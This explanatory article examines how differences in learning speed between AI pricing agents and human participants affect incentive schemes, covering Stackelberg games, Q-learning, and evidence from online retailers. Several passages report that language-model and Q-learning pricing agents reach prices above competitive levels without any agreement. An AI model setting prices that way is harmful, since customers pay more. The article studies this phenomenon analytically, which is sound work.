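# Incentives shared by fast-learning AI agents and slow-learning people

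## What makes one learner faster than another, and why does it matter for incentives?

An incentive scheme is any price, fee, reward or rule that one party sets to change what others do. Examples include road tolls, the commission an online marketplace charges its sellers, the fee a stock exchange charges for an order, and the rules of an advertising auction. Many schemes now apply to both people and computer programs. A shopkeeper who sets prices by hand may pay the same commission as a competitor whose software sets them around the clock. When the marketplace changes the commission, both sellers have to work out again which prices are profitable, and one will probably take longer than the other.

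One participant is a faster learner than another if its behaviour settles sooner after conditions change. Designers of incentives need to consider this difference because a rule that works well once everyone has adjusted may disadvantage those who are still adjusting. The difference also affects the choice between a uniform scheme, with one set of incentives for everyone, and a separate scheme, with different incentives for machines and people. The machine is not always the faster learner, because often it is fast only at something other than adjusting its behaviour.

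### Three kinds of speed

Reaction speed is how quickly a participant can act on news without changing its strategy. A driver who brakes the moment the car ahead brakes reacts quickly, but will drive the same way tomorrow. Update frequency is how often a participant can change its price, bid or action. A café that prints a new menu each season can change its prices only four times a year, even if the owner notices immediately that coffee beans have become more expensive. Learning rate is how much a participant changes its strategy in response to each new result. A commuter who gives up a route after one bad traffic jam has a higher learning rate than one who gives it up after ten.

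Repricing software, which monitors rivals' prices and changes a seller's own, shows how much reaction speed and learning speed can differ. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, cite a provider whose premium version reacts to a competitor's change within 90 seconds. Yet firms revise the software's rules infrequently, and providers advertise that a seller can "set it and forget it". The program learns nothing between revisions, so if its rule is to undercut the cheapest rival by a penny, it will keep doing so months after undercutting has stopped being profitable. Petrol station managers used to be in roughly the opposite position. Brown and MacKay recount that many managers looked at competitors' prices once a day on the drive to work and then changed their own by hand. They reacted slowly but could try a new strategy any morning.

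Experimenters can build the same separation into a market. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), 1,083 people each had ten minutes to design a pricing rule, which then set prices automatically. They played five games and could redesign the rule only between games.

Pricing agents that run on large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, are harder to classify by learning speed. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let such agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds. The underlying model stayed the same throughout, but the text it received changed. That text contained the prices of the last 100 rounds, the agent's own sales and profits, and notes the agent had written to itself a round earlier. This was enough for the agents to reach supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above those that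 ordinary competition would produce, without any training period in the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, also tested a cheaper arrangement. The model revised its plan only once every 25 rounds, and a program drew a price from that plan each round, so prices changed 25 times as often as the strategy did.

Some companies go further and retrain the model itself while customers are using it. The software firm Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, which typically receives a user's feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor releases a new version every five hours, according to daily.dev, a site for programmers.

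### What participants settle on

A participant that has finished learning should be playing a best response, the action that gives it the best result given what the others are doing. When every participant's strategy is a best response to the others, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A traffic game in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) illustrates both ideas. Fifty commuters choose each morning between two identical roads. The trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of commuters on the chosen road. If they split evenly, everyone travels for 60 minutes, and a commuter who switched alone would travel for 61.6. Nobody gains by switching, so the even split is a Nash equilibrium. If 47 take one road and 3 the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, and anyone on it could cut the trip to 26.4 minutes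 by switching alone.

Each of the 47 drivers on the jammed road would do best to switch if the others stayed, but if they all switch on the same morning, the jam moves to the other road. Ezaki and colleagues saw almost the same thing when 50 copies of a language model were given only their own recent travel times. Nearly every agent changed roads every morning, and the average trip took 96 minutes. A group can respond quickly without ever settling, so responding quickly is not enough to make a fast learner.

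In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to an action first, and the follower sees it and chooses the best response. Whoever sets an incentive scheme is normally the leader. For example, a city announces a toll and drivers respond to it. If the city chose the toll by predicting how drivers would behave once they had fully adjusted, fast learners will soon behave as predicted, but slow learners may take months.

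Which participant leads and which follows depends on the kind of speed involved. Brown and MacKay model a seller with a pricing algorithm and a slower rival. The seller leads if the algorithm has no speed advantage within a pricing period but the seller is permanently committed to it. The seller follows if the algorithm reacts instantly and the seller can rewrite it every period. So a strategy that rarely changes can be an advantage, because others have to take it as given.

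Neither idea describes how a participant finds its best response. Computer scientists often start from regret, the gap between what a learner earned and what the best single fixed action would have earned against the same moves by everyone else. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run it does about as well as that fixed action would have. A commuter with no regret in this sense would have no reason, after a year, to wish they had taken the same road every day.

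The guarantee has two gaps that matter for incentive schemes. First, it holds the others' moves fixed, although a rival might well have acted differently if the learner had. Second, Bichler and colleagues explain that two learners with only this guarantee can end up above the competitive price in a market where the cheapest seller takes all the customers. A stricter guarantee rules out regret over each price separately ("whenever I charged 8, I should have charged 7"). Two sellers who both meet it end up within one price step of the competitive price, but neither guarantee specifies how long learning will take.

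### Why some machines need a million trials

Q-learning, the algorithm behind much of the research on automated pricing, works by trial and error. It keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation, in effect a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave two simulated sellers one such table each. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, and the action was the next price. After every round the program changes one cell:

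$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the price chosen, π the resulting profit and *s′* the next situation. The discount factor δ, a number below one, makes later profits count for less. The weight α is the learning rate. Suppose a cell holds the value 100, the round brings a profit of 8, and the best cell in the next situation holds 110. If δ is 0.95, the new estimate of the cell's value is 8 + 0.95 × 110 = 112.5. A learning rate of 0.15 moves the cell from 100 to about 101.9, while a rate of 0.9 would move it to about 111.3.

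A higher learning rate does not necessarily make a program settle faster, even within one algorithm. A program that adjusts sharply to each new result also loses what it learned from earlier ones, so Calvano and colleagues kept the learning rate, α, between 0.025 and 0.25. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) estimated settling times for Q-learning sellers that cannot remember past prices, and found that the time does not consistently rise or fall as the learning rate increases.

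Q-learning is slow mainly because it updates its table one cell per round. With 15 possible prices, the table covers 225 situations and has 3,375 cells. The program has to visit every cell many times, partly by choosing prices at random. Its rival is experimenting too, so the best price keeps changing. In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs took 850,000 rounds on average to settle. A program counted as settled only when its preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Prices began to rise well before the programs met this strict test.

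Whether 850,000 rounds is slow depends on how long a round lasts. On a computer, the whole process took a few seconds. In a market where sellers learn something new once an hour, the same process would take about 97 years. Firms presumably train such programs in simulation first, and a fully trained program may learn little more once in use.

Other designs need far fewer rounds. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replaced the table with neural networks, so that each result also improves the estimates for nearby prices. This cut the time to about 50,000 rounds, although the high prices were mutual best responses in only 36 per cent of the cases tested. At one round an hour, 50,000 rounds still takes about six years, so a self-taught pricing algorithm can be slower than a person in calendar time. Frick contrasts this with studies of real petrol stations, where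 margins took a couple of years to rise after algorithms arrived, and human managers took about as long to learn to coordinate.

The information that participants receive affects how fast they learn at least as much as the algorithm does. Bichler and colleagues ran seven standard learning algorithms against each other in one simulated market. Some of the algorithms used the rival's price to work out what the seller would have earned at every other price that round. When both sellers did this, prices settled near the competitive level within the first 10,000 rounds. When neither did, settling took a median of 600,000 rounds, and some pairs needed several million. A platform that publishes more about its market probably speeds up learning, at least for participants who can process the information.

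### The cost of adjusting

Transition cost is what a participant loses between a change of rules and its own full adjustment. A small example shows how strongly it depends on learning speed. Suppose a marketplace changes its fees, and two shops, one run by software and one by hand, each lose £10 on the first day compared with what they would earn once fully adjusted. Let the daily loss then shrink exponentially, halving every *h* days:

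$$L(t) = L_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}, \qquad \text{total loss} = \int_0^\infty L(t)\,dt = \frac{h}{\ln 2}\,L_0 \approx 1.44\,h\,L_0$$

If the software halves its daily loss every day, it loses a total of about 1.4 days' worth of the initial loss, or £14. If the shopkeeper halves the loss every 30 days, the total is about 43 days' worth, or £433. (Adding up whole days instead of using a smooth curve gives 2 and 44 days' worth.) After a month, the shopkeeper is still losing £5 a day and the software almost nothing. Anyone who checked only the software at that point would conclude that the change had gone smoothly.

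The gap is thirtyfold only if both start with the same loss. A large automated seller that loses £400 on the first day has a transition cost of £577, more than the shopkeeper's, even though it adjusts 30 times as fast. Halving the first loss reduces the transition cost as much as halving the recovery time, and a designer may find the first loss easier to change.

In practice, adjustment is also uneven. Calvano and colleagues took pairs of Q-learning sellers that had settled and gave each seller a new opponent. Before the swap, the sellers earned about 85 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would make over ordinary competition. Just after it, they earned about 20 per cent. They recovered most of the difference in less than a tenth of the time they had originally taken to learn. The sellers lost profit during the transition, but their customers presumably paid lower prices.

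In other cases the loss never fades. Ezaki and colleagues told their 50 agents each day which road had been less crowded, and warned them that other drivers would probably switch to it. About 96 per cent of the agents then stayed on the same jammed road, and they were still there after 100 rounds, although any one of them could have saved more than an hour by moving. The loss for a group like that has an infinite half-life, and the total loss is also infinite.

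### Where the evidence comes from

Learning theory and simulation give exact learning speeds, but in settings much simpler than a real market. Records from online shops, petrol stations and stock exchanges involve real money, though they mostly cover automated systems that react fast and do not learn while in use. In advertising auctions, automated bidders can themselves be slow to adjust. Laboratory markets include real people, often competing against algorithms whose strategies the experimenters fixed beforehand. Traffic simulations model drivers and automated vehicles competing for the same roads.

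Few studies put live AI learners and real people under the same changing incentive. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, observe that behavioural research has mostly studied people dealing with people, and that models of mixed populations often place machines with fixed behaviour among individuals who adapt. This is nearly the reverse of a fast-learning machine beside a slow-learning person. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), both sides can learn, but the "learning humans" are also simulated. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated marketplace for testing AI agents, has so far tested only agents, and leaves adaptive learning and markets that mix people and agents to future work.

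Research on people and machines that adapt to each other is mostly about teamwork. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) reviews 77 studies, on tasks such as simulated search and rescue, where both sides want the same result. Few studies measure how fast people learn, even in related research on decisions people make with AI help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examined ten studies that gave participants feedback and found that only three reported results trial by trial. Without such data, nobody can say whether a realistic half-life for people is 3 days or 30 days.

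Two experiments had people and AI systems take part in the same task. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025) paired each person, recruited online, with a learning algorithm. The two players' actions together set the size of a circle on a screen, and the person's task was to keep it small. Ezaki and colleagues had 240 people and a set of language-model agents choose between the same two roads, in 24 mixed groups. The agents saw their own last five days of travel but were not retrained, and the formula for travel time stayed the same throughout. The results therefore cannot show how long the people or the agents would take to adjust to a new toll.

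## Does the faster learner come out ahead?

If no one else changes their behavior, a faster learner loses less while adjusting. When others are also adjusting, a participant's speed affects what the others learn, and this can matter more than the losses it avoids by adjusting quickly. In some models the slower party earns more, and a firm that can choose how fast its algorithm learns may choose a slow one. In other models the faster party settles on the behavior it prefers first, and the slower one has to adapt to it. Nearly all the evidence comes from theory and simulations of two learners, which don't measure how real people respond.

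### How slowness can make a firm the leader

Suppose two firms sell the same product and each decides how much to produce. The price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If the firms produce *q*₁ and *q*₂, firm 1's profit is

$$\pi_1 = q_1\,(12 - q_1 - q_2)$$

For any given *q*₂, this profit is highest at *q*₁ = (12 − *q*₂)/2. Firm 2's best response has the same form. Both firms play a best response only when each produces 4, so that is the Nash equilibrium. The price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

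Now suppose firm 2 learns so quickly that it always reaches its best response before firm 1 changes its output again. Firm 1's profit, once firm 2 has responded, is

$$q_1\left(12 - q_1 - \frac{12 - q_1}{2}\right) = \frac{12q_1 - q_1^2}{2}$$

The slow firm's profit is highest at an output of 6. Firm 2 then produces 3, and the price falls from 4 to 3, which benefits customers. The slow firm earns 18, a gain of 2, while its rival earns 9, a loss of 7. The slow firm has become the leader in a Stackelberg game, although no rule lets it move first.

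Firm 2 loses because it responds readily. If it kept producing 4 when firm 1 produced 6, it would earn 8 instead of 9, but firm 1's profit would drop to 12, giving firm 1 a reason to cut its output. A program that always moves to its best response takes the extra 1 in profit, which makes firm 1's high output worthwhile.

### Why slowness alone is not enough

Firm 1 reaches an output of 6 only if it judges each output after firm 2 has responded. Suppose both firms produce 4 and firm 1 tries 5. Firm 2 still produces 4 at first, so the price drops to 3 and firm 1 earns 15, less than before. Once firm 2 cuts its output to 3.5, the price rises to 3.5 and firm 1 earns 17.5. Firm 1 will go back to 4 if it looks only at the first day's profit, but if it waits, it will keep the higher output and may go on to try 6.

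A business owner who changes plans once a month and compares monthly profits could therefore become the leader without knowing any game theory, provided the rival's software settles within a few days. Demand also changes from month to month, so a gain of this size might be hard to notice.

The slow firm could also predict the response instead of waiting for it. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, designed a learning rule that does this. Their starting point is the gradient, which measures how much a small change in one's own action would change one's payoff. For firm 1 the ordinary gradient is 12 − 2*q*₁ − *q*₂, which treats firm 2's output as fixed. But firm 2 cuts its output by half a unit for every unit that firm 1 adds, and this supports the price of everything firm 1 sells. The leader's gradient includes that effect:

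$$\underbrace{12 - 2q_1 - q_2}_{\text{own effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\,q_1}_{\text{effect through firm 2's response}}$$

When the firms produce 6 and 3, the ordinary gradient for the firm producing 6 is −3, so the firm would cut back if it followed that gradient. The leader's gradient is zero, so following it would keep the firm at 6.

In this scheme the leader also has to learn more slowly than the follower, because the calculation assumes that the follower has already settled. Fiez and colleagues simulated two firms with a price of 100 minus total output and noisy information about profits. One firm had higher production costs, 5 per unit against 2. When both firms followed ordinary gradients, the high-cost firm earned about 944 and its rival about 1,115. When the high-cost firm led, it earned about 1,048 and its rival about 660, so leading more than made up for its higher costs.

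The method requires a lot of information, because the leader has to know or estimate how the follower's best response will shift. Its guarantees are strongest for zero-sum games, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. In other games, the two learners may cycle or settle at a point that is not a leader–follower equilibrium. If they do reach such an equilibrium, and the follower always has a single best response, it is a standard result that the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, while the follower may do better or worse.

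A party that moves first can also fail to use its position. *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory*, which deals with leaders who try to manage evolving populations, describes a "naive" leader who ignores how the population adapts. Such a leader may always apply the strongest measure available, believing this must be best. Someone who sets an incentive scheme can make the same mistake, and also chooses how often to revise the scheme.

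### What a difference in learning rates does change

Suppose now that neither firm waits or predicts. Each follows its ordinary gradient, and γ is its learning rate:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \gamma_i\,(12 - 2q_i - q_j)$$

Outputs stop changing only when the bracket is zero for both firms, which happens when each produces 4. The learning rate multiplies the bracket, so it doesn't change where outputs settle. However slowly firm 1 learns, it ends up with a profit of 16 and no lead.

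A firm may still gain or lose on the way to equilibrium. If firm 2 learns much faster, it will stay close to its best response while firm 1's output moves slowly towards 4. If firm 1 starts with an output of 6, it earns 18 at first, and its profit gradually falls to 16. If it starts at 2, it earns only 10 at first, while firm 2 produces 5 and earns 25. Learning slowly therefore prolongs a firm's initial advantage or disadvantage.

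If a game has more than one resting point, learning rates can also affect which one the players reach. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) simulates a game in which two players each choose a position on a circle. Each wants to be near a favourite spot but far from the other player, and the game has two stable Nash equilibria. With equal learning rates, the players reached the same equilibrium from both highlighted starting points. When one rate was ten times the other, at least one of those starting points no longer led there. *From friend to foe and back* models species that can help or harm each other. There too, the relative speed of evolution moves the boundary between the starting points that lead to each resting point, but not the resting points themselves.

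Chasnov and colleagues interpret their examples as favouring the slower player. The fast player keeps playing its best response as the slow player changes strategy, much as a follower would. In another of their simulations, four vehicles cross a circle while trying to save fuel and avoid each other, and they suggest that a vehicle might learn slowly in order to stay closer to its original route.

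The circle game does not fully support that reading, because a difference in learning speed can hurt both the slow learner and the fast one. The game's cost formula gives costs of −0.97 and −1.70 at the equilibrium that players with equal rates reached, and −0.32 and −1.29 at the other. Lower costs are better, so both players do worse there.

### Why a firm might choose a slow algorithm

In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) worked out which learning rate would be most profitable for a firm's pricing algorithm when a rival is also choosing one. In their model, two firms sell the same product at either a high or a low price. Each firm's algorithm has some probability of charging the high price, and continuously shifts that probability in the direction that raises current profit. Each firm chooses its learning rate once, at the start, and then collects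 profits for the whole period, with later profits counting for less.

In their numerical example, a firm's profit depends on the two prices as follows:

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges the high price** | 8 | −3 |
| **Firm charges the low price** | 9 | −1 |

The low price always pays more, so both algorithms end up charging it at any learning rate. Unlike the quantity-setting firm, neither firm here can gain a lasting advantage by leading, because the rival's best response never changes. A firm can influence only how profitable the transition is.

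A faster algorithm helps its owner directly, because the firm earns 9 instead of 8 by charging the low price while its rival still charges the high one. But it also makes the rival's price fall sooner. Cutting its price raises the rival's profit by 1 (from 8 to 9) if the firm charges the high price, and by 2 (from −3 to −1) if the firm charges the low price. The rival's algorithm adjusts in proportion to this gain, so it moves toward the low price twice as fast once the firm has cut its own. Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that a move by one side makes the same move more profitable for the other.

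The best learning rate balances the two effects. Suppose both firms start with a 90 per cent probability of charging the high price, and the rival's learning rate is 1. The firm's most profitable rate is then about 0.91. The rival would then do best to slow down too, and the two rates are best responses to each other only when both are about 0.48.

In the model, customers pay the high price for longer when both firms learn slowly. The high price lasts about 1.2 units of time when both learning rates are 1, and about 2.5 when both are 0.48. The slower rates also raise each firm's average profit, with later profits counting for less, from about 2.5 to about 4.3. The firms have not agreed on anything, and their algorithms would pass any test that looked only at where prices finally settle. Firms that care more about future profits choose even lower learning rates, because the equilibrium rate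 is proportional to how steeply they discount the future.

A small change in the payoffs can reverse the result. Suppose a firm that charges the high price against a low-price rival loses 1.5 instead of 3. Cutting its price then gains a firm 1 if its rival charges the high price, but only 0.5 if the rival charges the low one. A move by one side makes the same move less profitable for the other, which is called strategic substitutability. A fast algorithm now slows the fall in the rival's price, giving its owner more time to profit from undercutting. Each firm always wants to learn faster, so both choose the highest learning rate available, and if there is no upper limit, the contest has no equilibrium.

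Complementarity does not guarantee slow algorithms either. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues proved that a slow equilibrium exists only for some starting prices, and only when a firm loses enough if its rival switches to the low price. In the example, the firm loses 10, as its earnings fall from 9 to −1. They also report, from ongoing research, that faster learning is always better in zero-sum games and near a stable equilibrium. So the incentive to be slow arises during the transition, when prices are still far above where they will end up.

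The model is highly simplified. Each algorithm knows exactly which direction raises its profit, there are only two prices, and a firm cannot change its learning rate later. Still, the model suggests that adjusting prices slowly can be profitable whatever the reason for doing so. Two shopkeepers who lowered their prices slowly out of habit would presumably also earn high profits for longer.

### When the slow learner ends up following

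Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, found a simple game in which the slower learner became the follower, although researchers often assume that whoever updates more slowly acts as the leader. Two players each choose option A or option B. If both choose A, the first player earns 1 and the second earns 0.1. If both choose B, the first earns 0.1 and the second earns 1. If they choose differently, neither earns anything. Two firms are in this position when they need a common technical standard but each prefers its own.

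One player used an ordinary no-regret learning algorithm. The other used an algorithm with a stricter guarantee, which rules out regret over each action separately. The researchers built the stricter algorithm by running one copy of the ordinary learner for each action and dividing each round's feedback among the copies. With two actions, each copy received roughly half the feedback, so the stricter algorithm learned about half as fast.

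Over 100 simulated games of 1,000 rounds, the fast learner averaged 0.70 per round and the slow one 0.36. Chance explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it, since two identical fast learners averaged 0.49 and 0.58. The researchers then raised the slow algorithm's learning rate to compensate for the divided feedback, and ran 1,000 games. The fast learner averaged 0.53 and the formerly slow one 0.55, which suggests that the fast learner's earlier advantage came from its speed, not from the difference in how strict the two algorithms' guarantees are.

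Both players began by choosing at random. The fast learner found its preferred option first and was soon choosing it almost every time. The slow learner was still experimenting by then, and it could earn something only by choosing the same option. It had to take the fast learner's choice as given because the fast learner had already stopped changing. Firm 1 leads in the duopoly for a similar reason, since firm 2 has to take firm 1's output as given.

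Xu and colleagues found a larger gap in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The item was worth 1 to each bidder, so the best strategy was to bid 1. With about 20 possible bids, the stricter algorithm learned roughly 20 times more slowly than the ordinary one. The ordinary algorithm earned 0.41 per round and the stricter one 0.01, because the ordinary one soon bid the full value and paid only the stricter one's low bid. When the researchers adjusted the learning rates, they overshot and made the stricter algorithm the faster of the two. It then earned 0.16 per round and the ordinary one 0.03.

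In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, a fast bidder and a slow bidder each earned 0.11 when they competed. But two slow bidders earned 0.14 each, and two fast bidders earned 0.07 each. Slow learning kept bids low for longer, at the seller's expense, much as it kept prices high in the model of Askenazi-Golan and colleagues.

A program can also learn faster by experimenting more. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) studies firms that choose how often their Q-learning programs try an action at random (the exploration rate). The programs then play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The paper also simulates a pricing game with a similar structure, in which a high price corresponds to cooperation.

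Under some settings, the programs alternated between periods of cooperation and defection. A program that explored more learned sooner that defecting was profitable, and it gained at the other's expense until the other learned this too. This gives each firm a reason to raise its exploration rate above its rival's. In equilibrium, both firms chose more exploration than was good for their combined profit, though their profits stayed above the competitive level.

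However, exploring can lower a program's earnings. Conjeaud proved that if one program explores and the other never does, the one that never explores eventually settles on the competitive action. The explorer mostly does the same, but its random experiments sometimes lead it to cooperate. As a result, it earns less than it would in the competitive equilibrium, and its rival earns more. A participant that learns quickly by experimenting may therefore do worse in the long run, unless it experiments less once it has learned what it needs.

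### What decides who gains

Biologists have a similar disagreement about species that evolve at different speeds. According to the Red Queen hypothesis, coevolution favours fast-evolving species. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) modelled how species that help each other divide the benefits, and found that the slower-evolving species was likely to get the larger share. In a book chapter from the same year, they explain that slow evolution works like a commitment in bargaining. The slow species cannot back down quickly, so its partner adapts to it.

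Gao, Li and Wang (2015) showed in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* that either the faster-evolving or the slower-evolving species can have the advantage. In their model, members of each species either contribute to a shared benefit or freeload. A member does better by contributing if few members of the other species contribute, and by freeloading if many do. In each of the two stable outcomes, one species does all the contributing while the other freeloads. When one species evolved eight times as fast as the other, the faster species had the better prospects if there was no extra reward for joint contributions, but the slower one did if the reward was large enough.

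The starting point explains the reversal. If most members of both species contribute at first, members of either species do better by freeloading. The fast species usually stops contributing first, and the slow one then has to keep contributing. If most freeload at first, contributing is the better choice for both species, but the fast one usually starts first, so the slow one can go on freeloading. A larger reward makes contributing worthwhile from a wider range of starting points, so more of them lead to this second outcome, which favours the slow species.

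The same distinction helps explain the disagreement among the algorithmic studies. Whoever claims the better position first gains the advantage when both sides are cooperating or undecided, as in the cooperative periods in Conjeaud's simulations and the random opening of the game with two options. If both sides already insist on the better position, the advantage goes to the one that gives way last. Xu and colleagues note that the slow learner in their study would not have become the follower if both players had started out strongly favouring their own option.

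Outcomes can also be unequal when both players learn at the same speed. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated two players with identical learning rules who could respond to each other's previous move. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. From some starting points, one player permanently cooperated more and earned less, and neither could improve by making a small change. When the researchers raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4.5, the unequal outcomes disappeared.

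Raising the reward from 3 to 4.5 also turned strategic substitutes into complements. With a reward of 3, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. With a reward of 4.5, the gain against a cooperator falls to 0.5, while the gain against a defector stays at 1. In the model of Askenazi-Golan and colleagues, the same comparison determines whether firms want fast or slow algorithms. Whoever sets an incentive scheme can usually influence these gains, and therefore whether learning faster is an advantage.

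The designer should also consider what participants are doing when a new rule begins, since that is where their learning starts. If a marketplace introduces a limited number of discounted advertising slots that nobody holds yet, sellers with fast-learning software will probably work out their value first, and slower sellers will get what is left. If a city instead raises the toll on a road that everyone already uses, fast-learning drivers will probably switch to other routes first. The slow learners who stay then get a quicker trip for their toll because the road is less crowded.

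## What happens to prices when some sellers reprice faster than others?

When two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a slow firm can gain at a fast rival's expense, and customers pay less. Shops usually compete on price, which reverses much of this result. If one seller can reprice faster than another, theory predicts that both will charge more and earn more, and that the fast seller will gain the most. Evidence from online shops and petrol stations supports parts of this prediction, but most of that evidence concerns update frequency and reaction speed, not learning.

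### Five online retailers of the same medicines

For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) recorded the hourly prices of seven brands of allergy medicine, including Claritin and Zyrtec, from April 2018 to October 2019. They collected about 3.6 million prices from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens. Their results identify the retailers only by letter.

| Retailer | When it can change prices | Products repriced on an average day | Price of identical products, compared with A |
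|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any hour | 37% | – |
| B | Any hour | 9% | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day, early in the morning | 0.8% | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 2% | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 2% | 33% higher |

Retailer C had seven times as many opportunities to change its prices as D, but used them less. The researchers therefore inferred update frequency from the hours when prices changed, not from the number of changes.

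Brown and MacKay tested whether the fast retailers were responding to the slow ones by comparing weeks in which D changed a product's price on Sunday with weeks in which it did not. In the three days after a change at D, retailer A made about 0.8 more changes to the same product's price than its usual 5.7, and retailer B made about 0.3 more than its usual 0.9. If all three had been reacting to the same news, such as a rise in wholesale costs, A and B would probably have changed their prices before D, but the extra changes came afterwards.

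A and B took about 48 to 72 hours to respond, although they could change prices within an hour. Brown and MacKay suggest that the retailers needed time to collect and process their rivals' prices. A seller can therefore react much more slowly than its update frequency suggests. The data are evidence of automatic reactions, not of learning, because they do not show how often A and B revised their pricing formulas.

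### Why undercutting pays less

Suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. Shop 1's profit is

$$\pi_1 = p_1\,(12 - 2p_1 + p_2)$$

For any *p*₂, this profit is highest when *p*₁ = 3 + *p*₂/4, and shop 2's best response has the same form. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 4, sells 8 units and earns 32.

Now suppose shop 1 can change its price only on Sundays, while shop 2 can respond at once. Shop 2 will always charge 3 + *p*₁/4. Shop 1 knows this, so it expects a profit of

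$$p_1\left(12 - 2p_1 + 3 + \frac{p_1}{4}\right) = 15p_1 - 1.75p_1^2$$

The slow shop's profit is highest when it charges about 4.29, and shop 2, the fast one, responds with about 4.07. The slow shop then earns 32.1 and the fast shop earns 33.2.

Shop 1 could try to win customers back by cutting its price to 4.02. If shop 2 stayed at 4.07, the cut would raise shop 1's profit from 32.14 to 32.29. But shop 2 immediately drops its price to about 4.00, which leaves shop 1 with 32.02, less than it earned before the cut. Shop 2 is charging the price that earns it the most at each moment, not punishing shop 1 or enforcing an agreement, since the shops have made none.

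The size of the price rise depends on how long shop 2 takes to respond. In Brown and MacKay's model, the slow seller weighs its profit before the response against its profit afterwards. If α is the share of the week's customers who arrive after the response, the slow shop's price in this example is

$$p_1 = \frac{60}{15 - \alpha}$$

The slow shop charges 4 if shop 2 doesn't respond during the week (α = 0) and 4.29 if shop 2 responds instantly (α = 1). If customers arrive evenly and shop 2 takes two days to respond, α is 5/7, and the slow shop charges 4.20 while shop 2 charges 4.05. So even with a two-day delay, similar to the one at retailers A and B, the slow shop's price rise is 70 per cent of what it would be with an instant response.

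The slow shop moves first, as the slow firm did when firms chose quantities, but here the fast shop gains too. When the slow shop charges more, the fast shop does too, because prices in this example are strategic complements. The fast shop gains more because it can undercut the price the slow shop has committed to.

The slow shop therefore has little reason to buy faster software. If both shops could reprice equally often, the price would return to 4 and the slow shop's profit would fall back to 32. Brown and MacKay conclude that sellers who can choose their update frequency will tend to choose different ones. In their numerical example, both firms earn 1 when they are equally fast, but when their speeds differ, the fast firm earns 1.21 and the slow one 1.08. A firm might therefore pay to become slower than its rival.

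### Who pays for the difference in speed

In the example, buyers bear the whole cost. The slow shop's price rises by 0.29 and the fast one's by 0.07. Because demand follows a straight line, the buyers' loss is each price rise multiplied by the average of the quantities sold before and after it:

$$0.29 \times 7.75 + 0.07 \times 8.07 \approx 2.8$$

The two shops together gain only about 1.3. The rest of the buyers' loss benefits nobody, because it comes from purchases that no longer happen. The slow shop sells less (7.5 units instead of 8) and earns less than its rival, but still slightly more than it would if both shops were equally fast.

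Brown and MacKay estimated the same effects for the five retailers by simulating what would happen if all of them set prices at the same time. Compared with that simulation, differences in speed raised average prices by 5.2 per cent and total profits by 9.6 per cent. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay, fell by 4.1 per cent. Retailer A's profit rose by 22 per cent, while D's and E's rose by about 4 per cent each. If the effect were the same for all the personal care products these retailers sell online, buyers would lose about $300 million a year.

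These estimates depend on strong assumptions. In the simulation, fast retailers respond before slower ones make significant sales. The measured responses took two or three days, so the simulation may overstate the effect. The researchers also had no sales figures, so they estimated market shares from Google searches.

The price gaps between the retailers are a poor measure of how much speed affects prices. In the simulation, E would charge about 36 per cent more than A even if all five set their prices at the same time, mainly because E's customers are less likely to shop elsewhere. Differences in speed raise E's own price by only 1.7 per cent.

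### When the fast seller commits to a rule

The fast shop in the example always charges the most profitable price at that moment. A program can instead follow a rule that earns less today but changes what the rival does. In later work on algorithmic coercion, Brown and MacKay study a seller that reacts faster than its rival and keeps the same rule for a long time.

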